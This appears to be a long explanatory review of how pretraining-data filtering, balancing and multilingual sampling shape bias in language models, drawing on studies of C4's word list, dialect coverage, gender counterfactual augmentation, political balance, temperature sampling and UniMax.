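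According to the document counts in Deas and colleagues, the list reduced C4 by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. Documents that an automatic classifier identified as African American Language fell by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) provide the fullest comparison of such filters in *What Are They Filtering Out?* They reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and corpora, and found that newer reports usually describe harm filters in general terms without publishing the code. They then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive.

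They asked which people's mentions the filters remove. They used software to find names in the pages and matched these to a database, drawn mainly from Wikidata, that gives the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. An average sample had about 128,000 mentions of these people. Two thirds of the mentions were of Western men, and 16% were of "post-colonial" people, a category that covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The middle columns below give the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column is calculated from these percentages and the original counts.

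| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
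| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women, but the effect is small. Even C4's word list, the harshest of the five, lowered women's share of mentions by only about a third of a percentage point, and the two quality classifiers raised it. Women made up little more than a fifth of the mentions before any filter ran, so most of the imbalance comes from earlier stages or from the database, which has more men and more Westerners.

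The real loss from word lists may be larger than these figures. The experiment counted only the sentences with a forbidden word, but C4's rule discarded the whole page. The database also includes only people notable enough for an entry, so the experiment did not test text about ordinary women, or about groups rather than individuals.

The filters removed some text that their builders meant to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Other matches look like mistakes. The word that most often triggered C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's name. The second most frequent match on the hate-speech list was "married to".

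The filters also disagree about what is harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. A quality classifier can't replace either filter. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences, including a good deal of ordinary text, but kept more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

### A dialect in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues traced African American Language through the whole process. Of their twelve corpora, the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 had the highest share, yet only an estimated 0.18% of its documents contained the language.

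They found the texts with a classifier that had learned from Twitter posts which words go with which demographic groups. They counted a document if African American Language was its most likely label. The three native speakers, who had all studied linguistics or computational linguistics, then checked 1,054 of the texts from C4. They judged whether a person had written each text and whether it had recognisable features of the dialect, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action. If a text passed both tests, they also judged whether a native speaker had probably written it, whether it reinforced stereotypes, and whether a language model should produce such text.

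The classifier did poorly in the check. The speakers found dialect features in 44.7% of texts to which it gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the high-scoring texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Weighted by the number of documents at each level of confidence, about 42% of the hits were genuine. The speakers doubted that a native speaker had written roughly half of these, and most of the ones they doubted did not look human-written.

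Together, these rates suggest that perhaps twenty of every hundred C4 documents the classifier picked out were by someone who speaks the dialect. The true total could still be higher than the counts imply, because the classifier must also have missed some dialect texts, and nobody checked how many. But a developer who used the same classifier to give the dialect ten times its present weight would also give ten times the weight to documents it wrongly picked out, such as lists of rappers' names.

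Filtering also changes which features of the dialect remain. In C4 without the word list, the most common feature was the missing "is" or "are", as in "he running". With the list, it became much rarer relative to others. Since speakers from different regions and classes use these features to different degrees, Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may affect some speakers more than others. The list had much less effect on hip hop lyrics, whose overlap with the dialect documents fell only from nearly 15% to 12%.

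They then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. The Twitter-based classifier had labelled half of these texts as African American Language, with at least 80% probability, and the other half as White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the mainstream texts higher average scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

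In C4, the native speakers found no dialect features in at least two thirds of the texts above 80% probability. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "dialect" texts in the test were junk, such as lists and search terms, that a filter should score low. We therefore can't tell from the averages how much of the result is bias against the dialect and how much is sensible filtering.

A second test used text of known origin: tweets, lyrics, and transcribed conversations with speakers of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than both the tweets and the lyrics. This is encouraging, because everyday speech is closest to how people might address a chatbot. But transcripts of it are rare online, so a filter seldom has any to keep. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. A developer who wants better coverage would have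 to look beyond web crawls for writing and speech by members of the community, with their consent and their help in judging it.

### Even the other standard English

Underrepresentation affects standard varieties too. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared American and British forms in six pretraining corpora. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs that differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", or in vocabulary. For each pair, they calculated what share of the occurrences used the American form.

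| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |

They also wanted to capture differences in grammar and phrasing that lists of pairs miss, so they broke texts into runs of two to five words and looked up how often each run appears in American and in British books. A text counts as American if its more American runs outweigh its more British ones. The method sorted 1,500 news passages from American and British outlets with 93% accuracy. It labelled between 72% and 80% of the text in the corpora American.

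Nayeem and Rafiei describe American spellings as overrepresented, but that depends on which population the corpora are compared with. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a corpus proportional to the two populations would be about 83% American. By that measure, British spellings are overrepresented in five of the six corpora. Nayeem and Rafiei have a wider population in mind. Schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries follow British conventions, and if all their readers and writers count, American spellings are probably heavily overrepresented. The audit can't show how well those countries are represented, because a page that uses "colour" could come from Nigeria or the United Kingdom.

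### Better on whose tests?

Anyone who trains a model on Common Crawl has to filter it somehow. Most of a raw crawl is text that nobody would want a model to learn from, and leaving abuse in the corpus also harms the people it targets. Common Crawl deliberately leaves filtering to others. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in some country needs the pages that contain it to be in the archive.

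Filtering text also produces more capable models. To build FineWeb-Edu in 2024, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate its grades. Training a small model only on pages with good grades raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of mostly academic exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Gains like these can benefit everyone. A student in Lagos or Detroit who asks about photosynthesis needs a model that can explain it accurately, whichever variety of English its training text used.

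However, these tests resemble the text that the filter keeps. A filter that selects explanatory prose will help a model answer exam questions, which are written in such prose. Deas and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and video captions and are unlikely to contain African American Language. Developers who choose filters by benchmark scores therefore won't notice when a filter makes a model worse at understanding the dialect. Targeted tests can reveal some losses. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity.

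Even if benchmarks included a dialect in proportion to its speakers, developers might still choose a filter that harms performance on it. Suppose a filter raises scores on ordinary questions by 4 points and lowers scores on questions in the dialect by 30. If dialect questions make up 2% of the test, the average rises by 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 30, or about 3.3 points. A developer who looked only at the average would keep the filter and would need a separate score for the dialect to see the damage.

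## Should training data copy what people write, or be balanced across groups?

Even if a developer could recover all the writing that crawlers and filters lose, the proportions might still look unfair. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted gendered words in a 100-million-word corpus that researchers use to train small models. Male words made up 2.07% of the corpus and female words 1.03%. In their reconstruction of the much larger corpus used to train BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%.

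One view is that developers should copy the proportions found in existing text and correct any harmful behaviour later, because a language model's job is to learn how people write. The opposing view is that they should balance the data across groups, because the written record reflects who held power and who got to publish, and copying it prolongs old injustices. No developer copies the record exactly. The Olmo 3 team, for example, threw away most of its web crawl and gave extra weight to program code. The dispute is about whether fairness between social groups is also a good reason to depart from the record.

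### Correction before training or after

An association that a model learns can be harmful in one use and essential in another. Anthis and colleagues give the example of gender, which a bank may want to keep out of its lending decisions. A doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone writing an email about a conflict at work may need the model to account for how gender affects it. A change to the pretraining data affects all these uses, while a developer can tailor a later correction to one of them. This is a good reason to copy what people write in the pretraining data and make corrections afterward.

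A model also has to learn a stereotype to recognise it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the association between women and shopping. A model that hadn't learned this association could hardly explain why an advertisement that relies on it is sexist.

People who favour balance can reply that training can exaggerate the patterns in a corpus as well as copy them. *How far can bias go?* (2024) describes a test on Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, and OLMo, a model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents, counted gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation, and compared these counts with the genders in the model's output. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) summarises the result as showing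 that the base model amplified the biases in the corpus. Some of what models write also ends up in the training data of later models, which could exaggerate the pattern again.

Later correction may also be incomplete. Gadhia and colleagues had a small Olmo 3 model write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender, and repeated this after each stage of post-training. By the last stage, the odds that a worker was a woman were 3.14 times the odds for the base model, but large differences between occupations remained. In their statistical model, the odds for a carpenter are 0.006 times the odds for an artist. If half of the base model's artists are women, about 0.6% of its carpenters are. Multiplying both odds by 3.14 raises the share of women to 76% among artists and just under 2% among carpenters.

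Most real carpenters are men, so this doesn't show that post-training failed. Someone who wants stories to match the workforce may be happy with few female carpenters but object to the gender split among artists, while someone who wants parity will object to both.

### Two assumptions about the record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements like this to assumptions people seldom state. They distinguish the quality a decision ought to depend on from the measurement the decision-maker has. For example, a college may care about applicants' ability, but it sees only their grades and test scores.

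They call one assumption "what you see is what you get". It holds that measurements reflect the real quality with only small errors, so the college can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores similarly. They call the other "we're all equal". It holds that ability has almost the same distribution in every group, so a large gap in scores must come from the way the college measures ability. In symbols, for any two groups X_i and X_j,

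W(X_i, X_j) < ε,

where ε is a small number and W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average change in people's ability that would make one group's distribution match the other's. On this assumption, the college avoids discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes.

We can't tell from the measurements alone which assumption is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses the example of a court that predicts reoffending from arrest records, although police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. The invented figures below illustrate three explanations for the same arrest records.

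| Explanation | A: reoffend | A: caught | A: on record | B: reoffend | B: caught | B: on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only policing differs | 30% | 40% | 12% | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Only behaviour differs | 15% | 80% | 12% | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Both differ | 20% | 60% | 12% | 30% | 80% | 24% |

If the groups differ only in how they are policed, a model that copies the records will treat members of group B as twice as risky when they are equally risky. If the groups differ only in behaviour, forcing equal predictions will be unfair to group A. Friedler and colleagues prove that equalising outcomes prevents discrimination if the groups really are equal, and warn that it can otherwise discriminate against the group that actually does better on the quality being judged. More arrest records wouldn't help the court choose between these approaches. It would need outside evidence, such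 as surveys that ask people about crimes they committed without being caught.

"We're all equal" can also express a moral choice. Someone may accept that groups differ today, attribute the difference to bad schools or other things outside people's control, and conclude that decisions should ignore it. The activists who fought American life insurers in the 1880s made both factual and moral arguments. They questioned the evidence behind the old death rates, and they also claimed a right to equal treatment, which better data could not refute.

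Friedler and colleagues had decisions about individuals in mind, but their distinction also helps with text. If a developer wants to learn how people write, a corpus is a direct sample of that, so "what you see is what you get" is a reasonable assumption, apart from the gaps in who gets sampled. If the developer wants to learn what the world is like, the corpus is only a measurement, and it is always affected by writers' choices about what to mention. It is therefore consistent to trust a corpus on how Nigerians spell "colour" and distrust it on who is capable of running a company.

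### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They searched counts of short phrases from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned somebody's head 400 times as often as somebody's spleen.

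They also compared mentions of crashes with American crash statistics for 2006. The last column below divides the mentions by the crashes.

| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycles | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Planes | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough, since people also write about crashes in other years and countries. Even so, a plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

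Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why how often people write about something doesn't match how common it is. People leave out what their readers can take for granted, so they write about "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". They also write about what matters to them, so a report on a forest fire will give the number of houses destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. These gaps can mislead a program that learns from text. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its data on earlier times covered only famous people.

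A language model can avoid some of these mistakes because a sentence such as "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two, and an anatomy textbook will mention the spleen. So a model may answer a direct question correctly even if its corpus has very lopsided counts. But when it writes freely, its defaults depend on what writers usually mention and will give a poor picture of ordinary life.

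Developers may not be able to correct for reporting bias about gender with a formula. In experiments on colour, people asked to pick out a picture said "the blue banana" but never "the yellow banana", because bananas are normally yellow. If writers treated gender the same way, they would mention it mainly when it was unusual for the job, and developers could adjust the counts accordingly. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, looked for this pattern in 119 billion words from Reddit and three billion from Wikipedia. Across 37 occupations, they found only very weak correlations (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia) between how lopsided a job's gender split was and how writers mentioned gender.

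Reddit users mentioned gender more often for jobs that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.49. This held for both "male" and "female". Ju and colleagues suggest that people see women's jobs as more gendered in general. A correction that assumes writers simply point out the unusual would therefore be wrong.

### Three targets for one job

Copying "the world" and copying "what people write" can therefore call for different data. *Adding guardrails to advanced chatbots* (2023) gives American workforce figures in which women made up 26.4% of the 764,000 computer and information systems managers. If a corpus had 1,000 passages that gave such a manager a gender, 264 should be about women to match the workforce, or 500 for parity.

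The share in existing text is harder to determine for a single job, but the overall counts by Trhlik and colleagues can stand in for it. Female words were 33% of the gendered words in the small corpus and 42% in the reconstructed BERT corpus. If passages about these managers followed the same pattern, 332 or 415 of the thousand would be about women. A developer would then have to remove passages about women to match the workforce, or add some to reach parity. The true count for this job could easily be lower than the workforce figure of 264, in which case either goal would require adding passages about women.

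Parity can also lower women's share of an occupation, as it would for marketing managers, 58.9% of whom were women in the same workforce figures. The workforce target, meanwhile, requires choosing a country and year. Gadhia and colleagues, who compared their stories with American labour statistics, say they use the statistics as a reference point and don't think models should have to match them.

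A model's output may differ from all of these targets, even if its training corpus matches one of them. A chatbot tested in *Adding guardrails to advanced chatbots* used female pronouns in 40% of its short stories about computer and information systems managers, but in 30% of its poems and limericks about them. Gadhia and colleagues found that, for nearly all of 84 occupations, even the base version of Olmo 3 portrayed workers as female more often than labour statistics would suggest.

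### Adding a copy with the genders swapped

If a developer decides on parity anyway, counterfactual augmentation is a simple way to get it. For every sentence with a gendered word, the developer adds a copy with the gender reversed, so that "she repaired his car" also appears as "he repaired her car".

Trhlik and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on their 100 million words, which include speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. They used a small corpus because each training run took only about 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Adding the swapped sentences made the corpus about 59% larger. Based on the earlier word counts, male words would fall from 2.07% of the text to about 1.95%, and female words would rise from 1.03% to the same level.

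A model trained on the larger corpus might behave differently just because the corpus contains many sentences twice. To check this, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model on a corpus in which they had duplicated an equal number of random sentences unchanged.

They measured bias with two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which pair a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. A model with no preference would favour the stereotyped sentence half the time. They measured performance with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

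With the original corpus, the model picked up bias early in training. The swapped sentences prevented much of this growth in bias. With them, the model learned some grammar more slowly at first, but after longer training it performed nearly as well as the model trained on the original corpus. Random duplication caused the same drop in performance but only a small reduction in bias. So the swapping itself seems to account for most of the reduction in bias, and the drop in performance seems to come from repetition. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

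Trhlik and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite sentences with randomly chosen genders and races. This reduced bias more than simple swapping did, and performance improved slightly. Deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, also reduced bias, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences had less effect.

These results are good evidence that changing pretraining data can reduce a model's preference for stereotypes, but weaker evidence about chatbots. The models were small and learned to fill in missing words in a sentence, which is not how chatbots produce text. Scores on this kind of bias test also correlate only weakly with how fairly models perform in actual tasks.

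Even if the method works just as well on large models, it helps only the people the text describes. It changes the pronouns in existing sentences and adds nothing that women wrote, so it won't teach a model about experiences that women have had and men have not written about. It can also create falsehoods. For example, the United States has drafted men but not women into its armed forces, and a swapped copy of that sentence would be false.

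### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Wang and colleagues define difference awareness as the ability to recognise real or relevant differences between groups, and they wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to test it. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question is which item a clothing shop that bans headwear might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

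A model that treated every pair of groups alike would get half of these questions wrong, but it could do very well on most older fairness tests. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such tests and found that 32 counted any difference in treatment as bias. In late 2024 they tried ten models on their own questions. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

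They then prompted three of the larger models to avoid bias, using instructions from earlier research. This made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. Some models had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to avoid bias, they answered that neither sex was. When instructed to pay more attention to differences, the models recognised more real ones but also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't have.

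Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognize when groups should be treated differently, but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including some from 2026, first decide whether a situation called for treating groups differently and only then answer the question. This method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. If they are right, the models had already learned much of what they needed, which supports learning about group differences in pretraining and deciding later when they matter.

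However, Zhang and colleagues used only the four question sets that depend on values. One set contains questions about whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans to certain professions, and a "yes" scores higher where they are underrepresented. A person who opposes affirmative action would score badly even if they knew all the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the values behind these questions are disputable, and advise against averaging the eight sets into one score.

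Their distinction between facts and values suggests a partial compromise on training data. The share of computer and information systems managers who are women is a fact, and a model should get it right when asked. But a story opening such as "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the story should resemble the world as it is or as it ought to be. A model could report 26.4% when asked and still make half of its fictional managers women. Developers could therefore leave laws, statistics and histories unchanged and balance fiction and invented examples across groups. It's unclear how well a model would keep the two apart, because both kinds of text train the same parameters.

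Sometimes the model doesn't need a default. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and Google Translate has offered users both. Offering both works for a short translation, but it would be tiresome in a novel.

### Balancing groups that nobody has labelled

Swapping pronouns is possible because English pronouns mark gender. Balancing authors across groups is much harder, since few documents include their author's gender, and fewer still include the author's race, religion or income.

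A developer could try to infer these traits. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which commercial language models easily inferred personal characteristics from Reddit profiles. But to balance a corpus this way, the developer would have to profile millions of people who never agreed to it. If the inferences about their religion or sexuality leaked, they could seriously harm those people, even if they were wrong.

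Wrong guesses would also spoil the balance. Suppose that 2% of documents come from a certain group, and a classifier labels 95% of both those documents and all others correctly. Out of every 10,000 documents, it will pick out 190 of the group's 200 and 490 of the rest. If the developer then gives all 680 more weight, 72% of the added text will be by people outside the group. The same problem made it hard to find African American Language with a classifier.

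Removing all signs of identity from the text is hard to do without losing meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time in South America. If "Portugal" becomes "a country", the sentence no longer makes sense, because the reader can't tell that Alice probably speaks the language of Brazil. Identity also shows in less obvious ways, such as how often people use "I". Authors may also object to having their words changed.

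The number of groups grows quickly when developers consider combinations. Five attributes with four values each, such as four age bands and four income bands, give

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

combinations. A sixth attribute would raise this to 4,096. If each of the 1,024 combinations gets an equal share of the corpus, each gets just under 0.1%. A combination that describes one person in 100,000 would then have about 98 times its share of the population. Unless its members write unusually much, the developer would have to repeat their documents many times, and a few people's views would stand for everyone like them.

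Labelling errors also compound across attributes. If a classifier labels each of the five attributes with 90% accuracy and its mistakes are independent, it will put only 59% of documents in the right combination. The developer could balance each attribute separately and control 20 totals instead of 1,024, but would miss any gaps in the combinations.

All of this assumes the developer knows which categories to use. Gadhia and colleagues sorted workers into men and women because American labour statistics do. Ju and colleagues also looked for non-binary workers, but found the word "non-binary" attached to the occupations they studied only 40 times in Wikipedia and 101 times on Reddit, too few to analyse. A group missing from official statistics and seldom mentioned in writing will be hard to balance by either standard.

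### Political balance by voters, publications or evidence

People also ask for political balance in training data, which can mean several things. Suppose 45% of a country's voters support a wealth tax and 55% oppose it, but 70% of published articles about it are in favour because supporters write more. A corpus that matched voters' opinions would have 45 articles in favour for every 55 against. One that matched published opinion would have 70 for every 30, and one that gave each side equal space would have 50 for every 50.

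Balancing by voters gives weight to people who don't write, but the developer would need a poll on every issue and would have to update the corpus as opinions changed. Copying publications is easier, but it favors whoever has the time or money to publish most. It also favors governments that censor the press. The result of giving each side equal space depends on how the developer counts the sides. If opponents of the wealth tax split into a group that wants no new taxes and a group that prefers a land tax, dividing the space equally among supporters and these two groups gives opponents two thirds of it.

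Evidence matters more for some political questions than for others. Giving both sides equal space would be a clear mistake on whether human activity is warming the climate, because the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. Whether a wealth tax would raise much money is also partly a question of fact, so developers should give careful studies more room in a corpus than confident guesses, whatever voters think. Whether the tax is fair is largely a question of values, which studies can't settle. A single article often argues both points, so a developer can't easily apply one rule to the facts and another to the values.

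The political center also differs between countries. Britain's Conservative Party supports a health service funded by taxes and free to patients, while in the United States support for anything similar comes mostly from the left. An article defending the British system could therefore count as moderate in Britain and left-wing in the United States. Anyone who measures the ratio of left-wing to right-wing documents, or writes a law requiring a neutral model, has to choose a political scale first. Balancing by the world's population wouldn't solve the problem, because a user in a small country would then get defaults shaped far more by Indian and Chinese politics than by their own country's.

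## Does giving smaller languages a larger share cost the others?

Languages are easier to balance than authors' genders or political opinions, because a developer can usually identify a document's language from its text. The imbalances are enormous. English has about 9.7 trillion characters in mC4, a multilingual corpus that Google built from Common Crawl. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that this is over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. A model trained in those proportions would learn hardly any Yoruba. But if the total amount of training is fixed, every extra token of Yoruba replaces a token of something else, and all the languages must share the same limited parameters. Researchers have trained many models on different mixes to measure these tradeoffs.

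### Temperature sampling

The usual way to give smaller languages more room is temperature sampling. If language i has n_i tokens of text, its share of the training data is

share of i = n_i^(1/T) / (n_1^(1/T) + n_2^(1/T) + … + n_k^(1/T)).

The developer chooses the temperature, T. At T = 1, each language gets a share proportional to its text, and raising T makes the shares more equal. At T = 3.3, a language with 100 times as much text as another gets only about four times the share.

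Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens in one language, 10 billion in a second and 0.1 billion in a third, but can train on only 100 billion tokens in total.

| | Large language | Middle language | Small language | Passes over the small language's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| T = 3.3 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 47 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 333 |

At T = 1, the model trains on only a tenth of the small language's limited text. At T = 3.3, it trains on all of that text 47 times, but covers less than 8% of the large language's text once.

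Chung and colleagues list the temperatures used for five multilingual models released between 2019 and 2022, which range from 1.43 to 3.33. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which trains models on up to 200 languages, still uses an exponent of 0.3, equivalent to T = 3.33. Other developers barely adjust the proportions. For a corpus of English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia, *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) reports that proportional sampling would make English 94.3% of the data. Its researchers set T at 1.21 to lower English to 89.7%, its share in Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. This raised the combined share of the other ten languages from 5.7% to 10.3%.

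The formula does not determine the right temperature. Some developers choose it by habit and others by trial and error, and some methods search for the best shares automatically.

### What repeated text is worth

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives the number of passes over a scarce source as

r = h × D_total / D_target,

where h is the source's mixture weight, D_total is the length of the training run in tokens, and D_target is the amount of text the source has. The same share therefore means more repetition in a longer run. A 5% share for the small language in the example means 47 passes in a run of 100 billion tokens. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the length used for Apertus, it would mean about 7,000. A share that is sensible for a small experiment can be absurd for a large model.

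Repeats lose value because the model has already learned most of what the text can teach it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for this as part of a study of 774 training runs. If a language has U tokens of distinct text and the model trains on D tokens of it, the effective amount of data is

S = D, if D is no more than U;

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D is more than U.

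The first pass through a language's data counts in full. After that, each further token adds less than the one before, and λ determines how fast the value falls. If the data contains U unique tokens, the effective number of tokens, S, can't exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however long training lasts.

Here is what the formula gives for the small language, with λ set at 0.1 for illustration.

| Passes | Tokens spent | Effective tokens |
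|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 billion | 0.10 billion |
| 4 | 0.4 billion | 0.36 billion |
| 10 | 1 billion | 0.69 billion |
| 47 | 4.7 billion | 1.09 billion |
| 333 | 33.3 billion | 1.10 billion |

Four passes over the same text are worth nearly as much as four times the text. But if a developer moved from T = 3.3 to equal shares, the small language would get another 28.6 billion tokens of training and gain the equivalent of only 0.01 billion tokens of new text. The large language would lose 43 billion tokens to the small and middle languages.

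Repeated text can harm a model in real training, whereas in this formula it can at worst add nothing. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes at T = 3.33 and tracked their loss on held-out Yoruba text. The smallest model showed no obvious problem, but the largest clearly overfitted, getting better at the Yoruba text it had seen many times and worse at Yoruba text it had not seen. In a run four times as long, even the smallest model began to overfit.

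*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models suffer this damage after fewer passes, but *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that the best number of passes grows with the length of training. So no single limit on passes is safe for all models.

Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise and reproduce private details. People who write in small languages are most exposed, since a high temperature repeats their pages most.

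### A cap on repeats

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to make languages' shares as equal as possible without excessive repetition. The developer sets a maximum number of passes, N, and starts with the language that has the least text. That language gets an equal share of the training budget or N passes over its text, whichever is smaller. The developer then repeats this step for each larger language in turn, splitting the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.

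With N = 4 and the three languages above, an equal split would give each language 33.3 billion tokens. The small language gets only 0.4 billion, the most that four passes over its text allow. Splitting the remaining 99.6 billion equally would give the other two languages 49.8 billion each, but four passes limit the middle language to 40 billion, so the large language gets 59.6 billion. Compared with T = 3.3, the middle language's share doubles and the small language's falls by more than 90%.

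In tests on TyDi QA, a set of questions written by native speakers of nine languages, UniMax beat both proportional sampling and T = 3.33 by modest margins at every model size. In one longer run, the average scores were 83.1 for UniMax, 82.8 for T = 3.33 and 81.2 for proportional sampling. Under proportional sampling, however, the larger models did slightly better on the languages with more text, so giving smaller languages a larger share did lower scores slightly for those languages.

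Reducing English's share of the training data lowered its score surprisingly little. Proportional sampling gave English 47.7% of the data and UniMax gave it 1%, yet its score was only about 1% better with the larger share. Chung and colleagues think English benefited from what the model learned in other languages. The test may also understate the loss, because they trained each model further on example questions and answers before testing it, which could have helped the model trained on less English catch up.

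UniMax treats languages equally only if they have enough text to avoid the cap. When Longpre and colleagues used it on a corpus of over 400 languages, English got 5% and dozens of other languages, including Icelandic, got 1.42% each. Gujarati got 0.64% and Amharic 0.15%, because the corpus has less text in them. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 native speakers and Gujarati about 65 million, so the mix contains several hundred times as much text per speaker for Icelandic as for Gujarati.

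Even an equal split between languages would be very unequal between speakers. Chung and colleagues call uniform shares more equitable, in the sense of giving each language similar priority, but they ask whether a language is the right unit and suggest exploring a rule that counts every speaker equally. Under that rule, Gujarati would get over 160 times the share of Icelandic, and Icelandic might get too little for the model to write it well. Which rule someone prefers will depend on whether they care more about the survival of languages or about how many people a model serves.

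### The curse of multilinguality

The idea that languages compete for a model's capacity became well known through *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, a model for 100 languages. To see how many languages a model could hold, Conneau and colleagues trained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

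Conneau and colleagues found that going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, because the model could apply what it had learned in one language to another. Beyond 15, performance fell for all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this decline the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to the model's fixed number of parameters, which leaves less capacity for each language as more are added.

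If the researchers were right, adding languages should reduce performance less in larger models. When they made the 30-language model wider, it caught up with the 7-language one. An even wider 100-language model still lagged behind, which they attributed to its vocabulary, the fixed list of 150,000 words and word pieces that all 100 languages shared.

In experiments with a 100-language model, making each language's share closer to proportional to its available text improved performance in English and French and worsened it in Swahili and Urdu, while flatter shares did the reverse. A sampling exponent of 0.3 gave the best overall performance, and other developers adopted it.

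This evidence is old, and the models were tiny by present standards. XLM-R had 550 million parameters, and the experiments used even smaller models. The main experiment also added languages without training for longer, which gave each existing language less text as well as less of the model's capacity. The two effects can't be separated using the accuracy figures.

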